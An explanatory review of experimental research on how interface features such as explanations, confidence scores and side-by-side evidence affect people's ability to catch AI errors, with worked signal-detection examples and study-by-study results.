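# How interface design changes people's ability to catch AI errors: the experimental evidence

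## What it means to catch an AI's mistakes, and how experiments measure it

Human oversight of AI means that a person checks what an AI system recommends or does, and has the power to reject, correct or stop it. Examples include a doctor weighing a diagnosis suggested by software and a programmer reading a command before letting a coding agent run it. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, files or a command line.) Both see the AI's work through a screen, which may show only an answer, add reasons or a confidence score, or make the person wait or click "approve". Researchers in human–computer interaction run experiments to test whether these differences change how many of the AI's errors people catch and how much of its good work they reject.

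Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is based on the assumption that this kind of checking can work. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, high-risk systems must have interface tools that let people oversee them effectively. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) lists the start dates for this requirement as 2 December 2027 for the uses in the act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

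### The standard experiment

In most of the experiments, a participant sees a case and an AI's advice about it, then makes a decision. The researchers know the right answer to every case and have arranged for the advice to be wrong in a fixed share of cases.

*Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports a typical experiment. Participants read 50 short biographies from the internet and picked each person's occupation from a list of five. A simple statistical model's prediction appeared above each biography, and some participants also saw coloured highlights on the words that had influenced the prediction. Exactly one prediction in every block of five was wrong, so the AI was right 80% of the time. In other studies, the researchers write the mistakes themselves, and these are called seeded errors.

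In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) trace the design to the judge-advisor framework in psychology, in which a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. Researchers later gave the advisor's role to an AI, and such studies multiplied from around 2020.

If an experiment shows the AI's advice from the start and the participant agrees with it, researchers can't tell whether the advice influenced the answer, since the participant might have given the same answer alone. Researchers therefore usually have people answer first, then show them the advice and let them revise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance by behaviour. Twenty had participants answer first, and four showed the advice from the start (some papers ran both).

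If participants record an answer before seeing the AI's, researchers can compute the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. For numerical estimates, they can compute the weight of advice, which is how far the person moved toward the advice divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who guesses 40, is advised 60 and settles on 55 has a weight of advice of 0.75.

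Asking people to answer first also makes them think about the case before they see the AI's advice, which some interfaces are designed to do. Answer-first studies may therefore overstate how well people would catch errors with an interface that normally shows the advice straight away.

### Overreliance, underreliance and trust

Overreliance is accepting a wrong AI output, and underreliance is rejecting a correct one. Appropriate reliance is accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones, which requires some ability to tell them apart. A person who accepts everything from a very accurate system will get most cases right, but Raees and Papangelis would call this compliance rather than appropriate reliance.

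They also distinguish reliance from trust. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help, and researchers mostly measure it by asking people. Reliance is what people do with a given piece of advice. Either can occur without the other. A person may trust a system because it tends to agree with them, or may distrust it and have to use it anyway. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people also rely on AI to save time or reduce their workload, which doesn't require much trust in it. So if users of a new interface report more trust or healthier scepticism in a questionnaire, that is not evidence that they catch more errors. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review collected some self-reported measure alongside the behavioural ones.

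To measure overreliance, researchers have to split the cases by whether the AI was right, because a single average can hide where its help stops. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports results for 122 items where confidence was low, of which the AI had answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. Showing people the AI's leading answers raised their accuracy well above the unaided baseline on the 46 items, but brought no meaningful gain on the 76, where people adopted the wrong answer more often than not.

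Even after the split, "overreliance" can mean different things in two papers, so the same person can score differently. Suppose a participant answers 100 yes-or-no cases, each time before seeing the AI's advice, and the advice is wrong on 20 of them. On 12 of those 20, the participant starts out right but switches to the AI's wrong answer 6 times. On the other 8, the participant starts out with the same wrong answer as the AI and keeps it. On the 80 cases with correct advice, the participant starts out wrong 18 times.

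- By the plain definition they ended up accepting 14 of 20 wrong outputs, or 70%.
- A formula in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review counts only the 6 correct answers that the person gave up, and divides them by all 30 initial disagreements. That makes 20%.
- A third measure, relative self-reliance, looks at the 12 cases in which the person began right and the AI was wrong. They held firm in 6, or 50%.

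Each of these measures is reasonable. The last two isolate the influence of the advice, which a psychologist would want. For judging a safeguard, the 70% figure is the relevant one, because the error gets through whether the person or the AI thought of it first. From here on, the overreliance rate means the share of wrong outputs that people accept.

The review found that 13 of the 22 studies reported overreliance and only 8 reported underreliance. This imbalance matters because making people suspicious of everything is a very easy way to reduce overreliance.

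### Telling wrong outputs from right ones

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint signal in noise, separates suspicion from skill. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a way to think about people who oversee AI. A wrong output plays the part of the signal. Rejecting a wrong output is a hit, accepting one is a miss, and rejecting a right output is a false alarm. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is then

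d′ = z(share of wrong outputs rejected) − z(share of right outputs rejected)

where z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. A person who rejects wrong and right outputs equally often has a d′ of zero, however many errors they happen to catch.

Response bias is a person's general readiness to accept or reject output, whatever its quality. The usual measure is the criterion, c, which is minus half the sum of the same two z-values. A high c means the person needs a lot of evidence before rejecting an output.

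Take a reviewer who checks 100 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, on each of two screens.

| | Screen A | Screen B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
| Right outputs rejected (of 80) | 4 | 24 |
| Overreliance | 60% | 30% |
| Underreliance | 5% | 30% |
| Correct verdicts (of 100) | 84 | 70 |
| d′ | 1.39 | 1.05 |
| Criterion c | 0.95 | 0 |

A fall in overreliance alone does not show better oversight. Screen B halves overreliance, but the reviewer also rejects 24 good outputs instead of 4, and correct verdicts fall from 84 to 70. The reviewer has become more suspicious and also somewhat worse at telling wrong outputs from right ones. Sensitivity (d′) is z(0.40) − z(0.05) = −0.253 + 1.645 ≈ 1.39 on screen A, and z(0.70) − z(0.30) ≈ 1.05 on screen B.

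The count of correct verdicts also has a weakness, because a reviewer who accepts all 100 outputs without looking at them catches no errors but still scores 80, which is higher than the score for screen B.

Could screen B still be the better choice if errors are dangerous? It lets through 6 fewer errors at the price of 20 more good outputs rejected, so on these figures it comes out ahead once a missed error costs more than about 3.3 times as much as a false alarm. In medicine or security that is easy to imagine. There is a better option, however. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper from an institute that is developing a commercial test of AI skills, gives the standard rule for where a reviewer should draw the line. The evidence that an output is wrong should reach a likelihood ratio of

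β* = (share right ÷ share wrong) × (stakes of judging a right output ÷ stakes of judging a wrong one)

where the stakes add what a correct verdict gains to what a mistaken one costs. With 80 right outputs, 20 wrong ones and equal stakes, β* is 4, and the reviewer on screen A stands at about 3.7. That reluctance to reject was close to ideal. If the stakes are four times as high for wrong outputs, β* drops to 1, which is where the reviewer on screen B stands. But a reviewer who kept screen A and moved to the same line would catch about 15 errors and reject about 19 good outputs, better than screen B on both counts. (This assumes the textbook model of two equal bell curves, and a reviewer who can shift their threshold when told to.) A warning or an instruction might be enough to move a threshold, whereas better discrimination needs a screen that helps people see which outputs are wrong.

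*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* says that a test that scores only hits "rewards suspicion". It also describes a correction for when a person catches every error. The share of errors caught is then 1 and its z is infinite, so researchers add a half to each count and one to each total before computing d′.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI recommendations lowered people's decision threshold without significantly changing their accuracy. The 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, with simulated AI support that was right 70% of the time. Some got a recommendation, with or without further material. Others got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation, and a control group worked alone. Neither accuracy nor discrimination (d′) differed significantly between the groups.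 However, all the groups that saw a recommendation needed less evidence before saying the theme was present, with a criterion 0.19 to 0.34 lower than the control group's. People who only explored the evidence kept roughly the same threshold as the control group, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who got only a recommendation. Knowing more about the task improved discrimination but did not change the threshold.

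The signal here was the theme in the words, so Benk and Miller's d′ measures how well people solved the puzzle and doesn't directly measure how well they caught the AI's mistakes. Each person also did only 20 trials, half of them training, which makes a modest difference in d′ hard to detect. The evidence for the shift in threshold is stronger.

Catching errors and wrongly rejecting correct work can also vary separately when the overseer is a language model. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) asked five language models to accept or reject recommendations, some with planted errors, and varied how thorough the accompanying account of the work sounded. The models caught at least 99% of the errors throughout. In the most susceptible model, false rejections of correct work rose from 58% to 96% as the account grew more detailed. This result can't be assumed to hold for people,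 but measuring only caught errors would have missed the change.

Calibration and verification cost are both distinct from d′. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the judgment is correct, so 80% of the outputs that an AI marks "80% sure" should be right. Good calibration doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the errors. If an AI put "80% sure" on all 100 outputs in the example, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the reviewer would have no clue about which 20 to reject. Verification cost is the time and effort needed to find out whether an output is correct, and some researchers use it to predict when explanations help. Any comparison of screens should include it alongside d′, because a reviewer with unlimited time could redo all the work and would hardly need the AI.

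### Do long series of tasks breed overreliance?

Participants in these studies often judge 20 to 50 similar cases in a row for a small payment. They may get tired or bored, in which case some of the overreliance reported in the literature comes from the experimental setup. Zhang and colleagues designed their biography experiment to test this. Each block of five tasks contained one wrong prediction, and the order was random, so they could track overreliance from block to block. Some participants did all 50 tasks in one sitting, while others received the ten blocks by phone message as separate sessions at least an hour apart.

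Within a single sitting, the fitted rate of overreliance rose from about 47% in the first block to about 60% in the tenth. Over the same blocks, people agreed with the AI more often and put in less effort, spending less time on each task.

The comparison between one long session and many short ones was meant to show why overreliance rose over time, but the results were unclear. Session format made no significant difference to participants' overall rates. In the block-by-block analysis, people with short sessions were more overreliant, the reverse of what the fatigue explanation predicts, although those among them who saw no highlights did not get worse over time. With 47 participants spread over four conditions, all of this is weak evidence. Participants also complained about the number of sessions, so the short format may not have given them the relief the researchers intended. Overreliance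 may instead have risen because people come to trust any system that is mostly right, however the tasks are spaced. That would be a problem well outside the laboratory, similar to how people become habituated to repeated permission requests from software.

The study does establish that the rate of overreliance depends on when in the series researchers measure it, so good results for a screen over ten cases don't establish that it will do well over fifty.

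The choice of participants also limits what these experiments can show. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, and about half of the papers acknowledged that the task had little to do with what their participants knew or cared about. Seven studies used a simulated AI. This evidence is more useful for comparing interfaces than for predicting how many errors a radiologist or an accountant would miss.

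### When the AI is an agent

People can check an agent's work at several stages, rather than judging one answer to one case. They may judge its plan before the work starts, or a single action it is about to take, such as deleting a file. They may also judge the finished work, perhaps with a trace, which is a record of the agent's steps, reasoning and screenshots.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants reviewed an AI's plan for a piece of writing and the resulting draft for each of five projects, three of which contained deliberately inserted errors. Accepting a faulty draft counted as overreliance, and doubting or needlessly correcting a sound one counted as underreliance.

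It is harder to measure whether people catch errors when the AI's work is long or develops over repeated exchanges. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the usual measures are designed for a clear decision point and an output that is either right or wrong. A long piece of AI work can be sound in most places and wrong in one, and a person may accept the structure while doubting a figure. In repeated exchanges, it also becomes hard to tell which ideas came from the person and which from the AI. If an experimenter asks only for a single verdict on the whole, a reviewer who rejects a faulty report for the wrong reason is counted as having caught the error. Also asking where the error is helps identify such cases.

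Studies of agents' work also collect few judgments from each participant. A participant can judge fifty biographies in about twenty minutes, but a single piece of an agent's work may take that long. A person who judges three faulty projects and two sound ones, and gets all five right, has a d′ of about 2.1 after the usual correction. Missing one error lowers it to 1.3. That drop of about 0.8 is more than twice the difference between screens A and B, so researchers have to pool results from many people before they can interpret a difference between two screens.

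## Explanations shown beside a recommendation

The most common way to help someone check an AI's recommendation is to show a reason next to it. The reason may be a highlight over the words or image regions that counted most towards the answer, a few sentences of argument, a similar past case, or a note on what would have changed the result. Researchers call the field that builds such displays explainable AI. They hope that a wrong answer will often come with a bad reason, and that a person who reads it will doubt the answer.

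By 2020 several experiments seemed to support this, because people made more accurate decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in the experiments they reviewed, the AI working alone did better than people working with its help. In a study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the AI 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%. When the AI is that much more accurate than people, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their scores, even if they never look at its reasons.

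### People and an AI of equal skill

Bansal and colleagues therefore set up tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. In two, participants read 50 reviews of beers or books and decided whether each was mostly positive or negative. In the third, they answered 20 four-option logic questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. The researchers chose cases so that the AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. People working alone in pilot studies had scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions.

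The researchers recruited 1,626 crowd workers, and after screening about 100 people completed each version of each task. One group worked alone. Another saw the AI's answer and its confidence, given as a percentage. The remaining groups saw the answer, the confidence and an explanation, which came in three forms:

- an explanation of the AI's chosen answer only;
- an explanation of the chosen answer and of the runner-up;
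- an "adaptive" version, which added the runner-up only when the AI's confidence was low.

For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the most influential phrases in colour. For the LSAT, it was a written argument of one or two sentences. Participants saw the AI's answer from the start, earned a bonus for every correct decision and found out after each case whether they had been right.

On beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, the AI alone 84%, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence 89%. Researchers call it complementary performance when a person and an AI together do better than either alone. It also occurred on the other two tasks, where the same display raised people's accuracy by 2.2% on book reviews and 20.1% on the LSAT, relative to people working alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. On beer reviews, people who also saw highlights for the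 chosen answer scored 88%. Highlights that one of the researchers picked by hand did no better, although 70% of people who saw the hand-picked adaptive version on beer reviews rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects cancelled out, so average accuracy stayed flat. This pattern is consistent with people becoming more inclined to accept the AI's answer, with no sign that they got better at telling whether it was right.

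The content of the explanations largely explains this. The highlighting software looked for words that supported the AI's answer, so when the AI mistook a negative review for a positive one, the software highlighted the most positive passage. One example in the paper is a review that opens positively and ends negatively. Someone who reads only the highlighted opening will agree with the AI and be wrong. The LSAT arguments were even more one-sided. The preparation book explained only the correct answers, so one of the researchers wrote an argument for each wrong option, in the same tone and at the same length, which meant that participants who received wrong advice also received a competent argument for it.

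Few participants seem to have used the explanations as a check. Bansal and colleagues coded 409 written comments about how people had used the AI, of which 138 mentioned the explanations. Twenty-nine said the explanations helped them skim the text faster, and only 17 said they used them to test the AI's reasoning.

The exception was book reviews, where an explanation of the AI's chosen answer improved accuracy by 5% on the cases that the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect this happened because people could see most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews for themselves. Participants got feedback after every case, so they soon saw the AI make an obvious mistake, and 30% said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% on the LSAT. Feedback could also make people rely on the AI more. After getting several beer reviews wrong alone, one participant "just switched to going with Marvin's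 recommendation every time" (Marvin was the AI's name). Persuasive explanations are presumably most likely to mislead people who have no firm answer of their own.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offered a rival account in which overreliance is a choice. They proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain, not necessarily consciously, and accept the answer when checking isn't worth the effort. On this view, explanations failed in earlier experiments because checking them took about as much work as doing the task.

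The paper puts the model in words. In its simplest form it amounts to an inequality, in which a person checks the AI's answer when

(accuracy with checking − accuracy of the AI) × reward for a correct answer > cost of checking

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and a careful check would catch every error. Checking then adds 20 percentage points of accuracy. If a correct answer pays 50 cents, the check is worth 10 cents. If it pays one cent, the check is worth a fifth of a cent, and hardly anyone will bother. An explanation can help only if it makes checking easy enough to be worth the effort. On an easy task, checking already takes little effort, so an explanation can't save much. On a hard task, if the explanation is as hard to follow as the task itself, checking still takes a lot of effort and people accept whatever the AI gives them.

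To test this, Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes, because they could vary the difficulty. Participants saw a maze with four possible exits and an AI's suggestion of which one was real. The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. The simulated AI was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted route from the start to the suggested exit, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall. Across five studies with 731 crowd workers, the researchers varied one part of the inequality at a time.

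The first study varied task difficulty. Without explanations, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on small ones. The highlighted route made no difference on small mazes, where people could easily find the way themselves. It made no clear difference on medium mazes either, which the researchers had not expected. On large mazes it reduced overreliance, and accuracy also rose, so people had not merely become more suspicious of every suggestion.

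In the second study, some people got the route as a list of directions ("left, left, up, right") beside the maze. The list contained the same information as the highlighted route, but people had to trace each step by hand to check it. People who got the list accepted more wrong suggestions than people who got the highlights, on both medium and large mazes. The list group did no better than people who got no explanation.

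A small exploratory study took the opposite approach and made errors as obvious as possible. In one version, the suggested route turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 participants who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, but the group was small and each person judged only a handful of wrong suggestions. The display also requires a system that can detect where its own answer goes wrong, and such a system could give a different answer instead. The result is better read as an upper limit on how much explanations can help than as a practical design.

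In the fourth study, 114 participants worked on large mazes, earning one cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions for the higher bonus, and the highlighted route helped in this study too.

The last study tried to measure directly how much people value an explanation. Participants chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits for solving it with an explanation as well. After each choice, the researchers adjusted the lower offer towards the amount that would make the two options equally attractive to that person. People gave up about 17 more credits for the highlighted route on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for it than for the written list. They were willing to give up credits for explanations in roughly the situations where explanations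 saved work.

These studies show that explanations can help people catch errors when they let people check the AI's answer, but that condition is hard to meet. With a route drawn through a maze, anyone can see whether it crosses a wall without solving the maze. Highlighted words in a review don't allow that kind of check, because they can accurately show which words influenced the AI even when its answer is wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they used "perfect" explanations and that real systems seldom supply them.

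The cost-benefit model also doesn't explain why people accepted more wrong answers when they were shown the LSAT arguments. If the arguments had only been too laborious to check, people should have ignored them and accepted wrong answers about as often as before. The laborious written directions in the maze studies had no such effect, probably because a list of turns isn't an argument. Explanations seem to affect people both by changing how much work it takes to check an answer and by making the answer more convincing, and they can make it more convincing without changing the work.

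### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Crowd workers solving a maze have little at stake and no training for the task. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, studied a similar question with clinicians. Each clinician read nine short case descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. According to MDedge, a medical news service, the first two cases came without AI, the next six with an AI model's predictions, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

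Three of the six AI-assisted cases used a standard model, and the other three used one the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 457 clinicians to see the predictions alone (231) or with explanations (226), according to McKnight's Senior Living, a trade publication. The explanations were images that marked what the model had based its prediction on.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a biased model that used low bone density in patients over 80, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis. The images shown as explanations pointed directly to this fault. If explanations help people catch errors by exposing bad reasons, they should have done so here.

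Clinicians working without AI were right in 73.0% of their judgments. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 points with explanations showing which features the model used. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations, and *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* concluded that adding them did not make up for the loss. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* puts the drop with explanations at about nine points, which leaves accuracy near 64%.

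Unlike the LSAT participants, the clinicians weren't more inclined to follow bad advice when they saw explanations, and if anything the loss was slightly smaller. But making the fault visible helped them very little. Everyone knows that a route can't pass through a wall, whereas a clinician who sees a mark over a bone has to work out that the model is using a faulty rule, and then decide how far to discount its prediction. That takes knowledge of how such models fail, which medical training doesn't ordinarily provide. The study was a survey with written cases, and each clinician saw only three biased predictions, so it can't show whether doctors would learn to recognise the fault over weeks of use.

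Doctors can now also get advice from language models, in the form of fluent arguments for a diagnosis instead of marks on an image. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised simulation in which physicians interviewed an AI-simulated patient by voice, with or without an AI assistant. The researchers predicted that the assistant would improve diagnoses and also lead physicians to submit more diagnoses that matched its wrong suggestions. Because the groups differed in whether they had the assistant at all, the comparison can measure overreliance in general but can't isolate the effect of an explanation.

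### Explanations from language models

Highlights of influential features remain the most studied kind of explanation, but newer work has added little evidence that they help. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people approve or reject eight loan applications with different kinds of help. Explanations that ranked the applicant's features by importance did not improve accuracy. Counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the AI to decide differently, did improve it, even though participants found them harder to understand. However, counterfactuals increased reliance on the AI mainly when the AI was right. This is useful for reducing underreliance but is weak evidence that people caught more errors.

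Language models brought a bigger change, because they can write a tailored argument for any answer at almost no cost. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that tested such arguments on university students, who were paid for each correct answer.

The first experiment separated the effect of the AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. Twenty-seven students solved visual puzzles by picking the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own, then saw an explanation and could revise again. The explanation was either a written argument or a heatmap of the image areas that most influenced the AI's answer.

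Seeing the AI's explanations made the 27 students more confident in their answers but did not measurably improve their accuracy. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when the AI's answer appeared and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a five-point scale, stayed flat after the answer (3.66, then 3.61) and rose to 3.81 after the explanation, a statistically significant increase. Where the AI was wrong, 33.7% of the students' answers were correct both before and after they saw its explanation. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a small gain in accuracy.

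A second experiment gave 100 students ten hard puzzles of the same kind, with an AI that was right on six. Students working alone scored 24.6%, and every group with AI help scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences between the kinds of help. Students who saw written explanations agreed with 84.2% of the right answers but corrected only 16.2% of the wrong ones. Students who saw the AI's probabilities for each option corrected 37.5%, a difference that fell just short of significance. The explanations and the probabilities also came from different models, so the two groups did not face the same mistakes.

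The third experiment used ten LSAT questions and had a quite different result. The AI, this time ChatGPT-5, again answered six correctly. Eighty students saw its answer either alone or with one of three additions, with 20 students assigned to each version.

| Shown beside the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
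| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who read the model's own explanations accepted more right answers and also corrected more wrong ones. A change in how readily they accepted answers can't explain both gains, so the explanations must have helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. They were also the only group to score higher than the AI, which scored 60%. The other three groups would have scored higher by accepting every answer.

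ChatGPT-5's explanations may have worked where those of Bansal and colleagues had failed on the same kind of question because the wrong arguments were produced differently. In the 2020 study, a researcher deliberately argued for each wrong option, and a person who knows the right answer can hide the weak point in such an argument. ChatGPT-5 produced its arguments while getting the question wrong, so they may have contained the mistake in a form that a careful reader could find. The expert explanations in the newer experiment came from the earlier study, and they did help less. This explanation is a conjecture, since the model's explanations could also have differed in length and detail, and Cohen and colleagues did not vary these separately.

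The contrast between puzzles and LSAT questions fits the cost-benefit model fairly well. To check a written argument about a grid of shapes, a student has to translate each sentence back into the picture, much as people in the maze study had to trace written directions. LSAT questions don't require this translation because the question and the argument are both written. Cohen and colleagues give the same reason, but note that the tasks also differed in the AI model and the quality of its explanations.

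Each LSAT group made only 80 judgments of wrong answers (20 students with four each). The paper prints the same test statistic for accuracy and for error correction, which looks like a copying mistake and makes it hard to say how firm the error-correction result is. Even students in the best group left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

### Explanations beside the evidence itself

An explanation is the AI's account of why an answer is right. A person could instead look at the material the AI worked from. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied what people do when they have both the explanation and the source material. Each of 208 crowd workers assessed eight claims of the sort fact-checking sites examine, such as whether a windmill can ever generate the energy used to build it. A language model judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty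 as a percentage. Half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants had five minutes per claim and decided whether to use the verdict or do more research.

One group saw an explanation of the verdict. A second group saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, which pointed to passages that agreed or conflicted with each other and with the claim. The third group saw only the verdict and the percentage. Everyone could click boxes in the same window to open the two documents the model had used.

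The next table uses the measures from the first section and counts "do more research" as a rejection. The d′ values are calculated from each group's average rates.

| | Wrong verdicts accepted | Right verdicts rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 35.5% | 27.2% | 0.98 |
| Explanation of the verdict | 39.5% | 23.9% | 0.98 |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 32.1% | 28.6% | 1.03 |

People in the three groups were almost equally good at telling correct verdicts from wrong ones, and Warren and colleagues found no significant effect of the explanations on how often people used the AI's verdicts. As one would expect, people accepted slightly more verdicts, both correct and wrong, after reading a case for the verdict, and slightly fewer after reading about the AI's uncertainty. But each person judged only four wrong verdicts, so the experiment could not show whether a gap of a few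 points was real.

Participants used the evidence far more than the researchers had expected from earlier studies, where the sources sat behind links to other websites and people clicked on them only 10% to 28% of the time. In this study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Participants also named the evidence as a basis for their decision more often than anything else on the screen. Putting the documents in the same window probably made checking easier, although participants also knew that evaluating claims was the whole task.

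Explanations made people less likely to open all the documents. Without an explanation, 83% did so, compared with 55% and 57% in the two explanation groups. Even so, the explanation groups did not accept measurably more errors. Some participants compared the explanations with the documents. One wrote that "sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic", and others became wary when the two disagreed.

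The experiment can't show whether the evidence protected people from persuasive explanations, because every group had it. The pilot sessions suggest that it mattered, though. In those sessions, Warren and colleagues first asked participants whether a claim was true, and people read the documents and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added the time limit to draw attention back to the AI's output. A person with good evidence and enough time can do the task alone, so the AI makes little difference, whether it is right or wrong.

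Evidence has its own weaknesses as a safeguard. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, to keep participants' opinions of particular publishers out of the results, and people tried to guess reliability from the style of the text. Some took the mere presence of statistics as a sign of credibility. An AI that selects its own evidence could pick documents that look convincing for the wrong verdict, which would make the check much less independent. (Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reprints this experiment as a thesis chapter, so the two publications count as one result.)

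### Pooled results

Experiments differ so much in task, AI and participants that researchers have tried to combine their results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experimental studies, comparing people working with an AI against whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). It tended to do better than people alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

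*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, summarizes the 2024 study and lists three factors associated with better or worse human-AI combinations: human ability, AI ability and the type of task. The list does not include explanations or confidence displays.

The follow-up covers 420 papers, almost all of them newer research, and includes only experiments with generative AI, leaving out simple predictive models. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the team checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. People with AI help clearly outperformed people without it (g = 0.53), but once again did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). This time explanations made a difference in one of the two comparisons, with larger gains over people working alone in experiments where the AI's output came with an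 explanation (p = 0.002).

This is the most favourable pooled result for explanations so far, but it is easy to overinterpret. The team tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and treats the differences as descriptive. Experiments with explanations may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as the task or the participants' skill. More importantly, the result measures gains over people working alone, the same measure that misled researchers before 2020. The 2026 analysis found that people gained most from AI help where the AI was better than they were, and there they can improve just by agreeing with it. Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and the team reports no benefit of explanations on that stricter comparison.

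## Confidence scores and statements of doubt

A confidence score is the AI's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. Unlike an explanation, it contains no argument for the answer, and a low score is a direct hint to look more closely. The experiments on beer reviews and LSAT questions can't show whether such scores help, because everyone who saw the AI's answers also saw its confidence. The same is true of the fact-checking study in which people could open the source documents.

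### Predicting incomes with and without a score

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) varied the confidence score itself. Seventy-two crowd workers read profiles from 1994 US census data and predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile listed eight attributes, such as age, occupation and marital status, and showed how many people in ten with each attribute earned that much. After 20 practice cases, participants judged 40 more. They recorded their own prediction, saw some information about the AI, and then chose between their prediction and the AI's. They earned 5 cents for each correct final choice and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

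Half the participants saw the AI's confidence, expressed as how many times in ten it would be right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these scores were well calibrated. They also drew the cases evenly from five bands of confidence between 50% and 100%, so participants saw more cases in which the AI had low confidence than they would in ordinary use.

People used the score to adjust their trust case by case. Without it, they switched to the AI's prediction about equally often whatever the AI's confidence. With the score, they switched more often when it was above 80%, and there was little difference below that. The pattern was the same among participants who had to decide whether to hand a case over to the AI without seeing its prediction.

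Their final predictions were no more accurate as a result. People alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. When the AI's confidence was high, people had mostly reached the same answer already, so switching to its answer could rarely help. When its confidence was low, the cases were hard for people too, and their own predictions were still less accurate than the AI's.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy suggest that a confidence score improves joint decisions only if the person knows something the model doesn't, but their own attempt to create such a situation had no clear effect. Half the participants worked with a model trained without marital status, the most informative attribute. They knew they had this extra information but did no better than the others. However, the reduced model was almost as accurate as the full one (83% against 84% on a separate test set), so the attribute can't have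 given people much of an advantage. Each of the eight versions of the experiment also had only nine participants.

The results are grouped by the AI's confidence, not by whether it was right. But when scores are calibrated, most high-confidence predictions are correct, so the extra switching will mostly have led people to accept good advice, along with a few incorrect predictions. There was much less evidence that low scores led people to reject bad advice.

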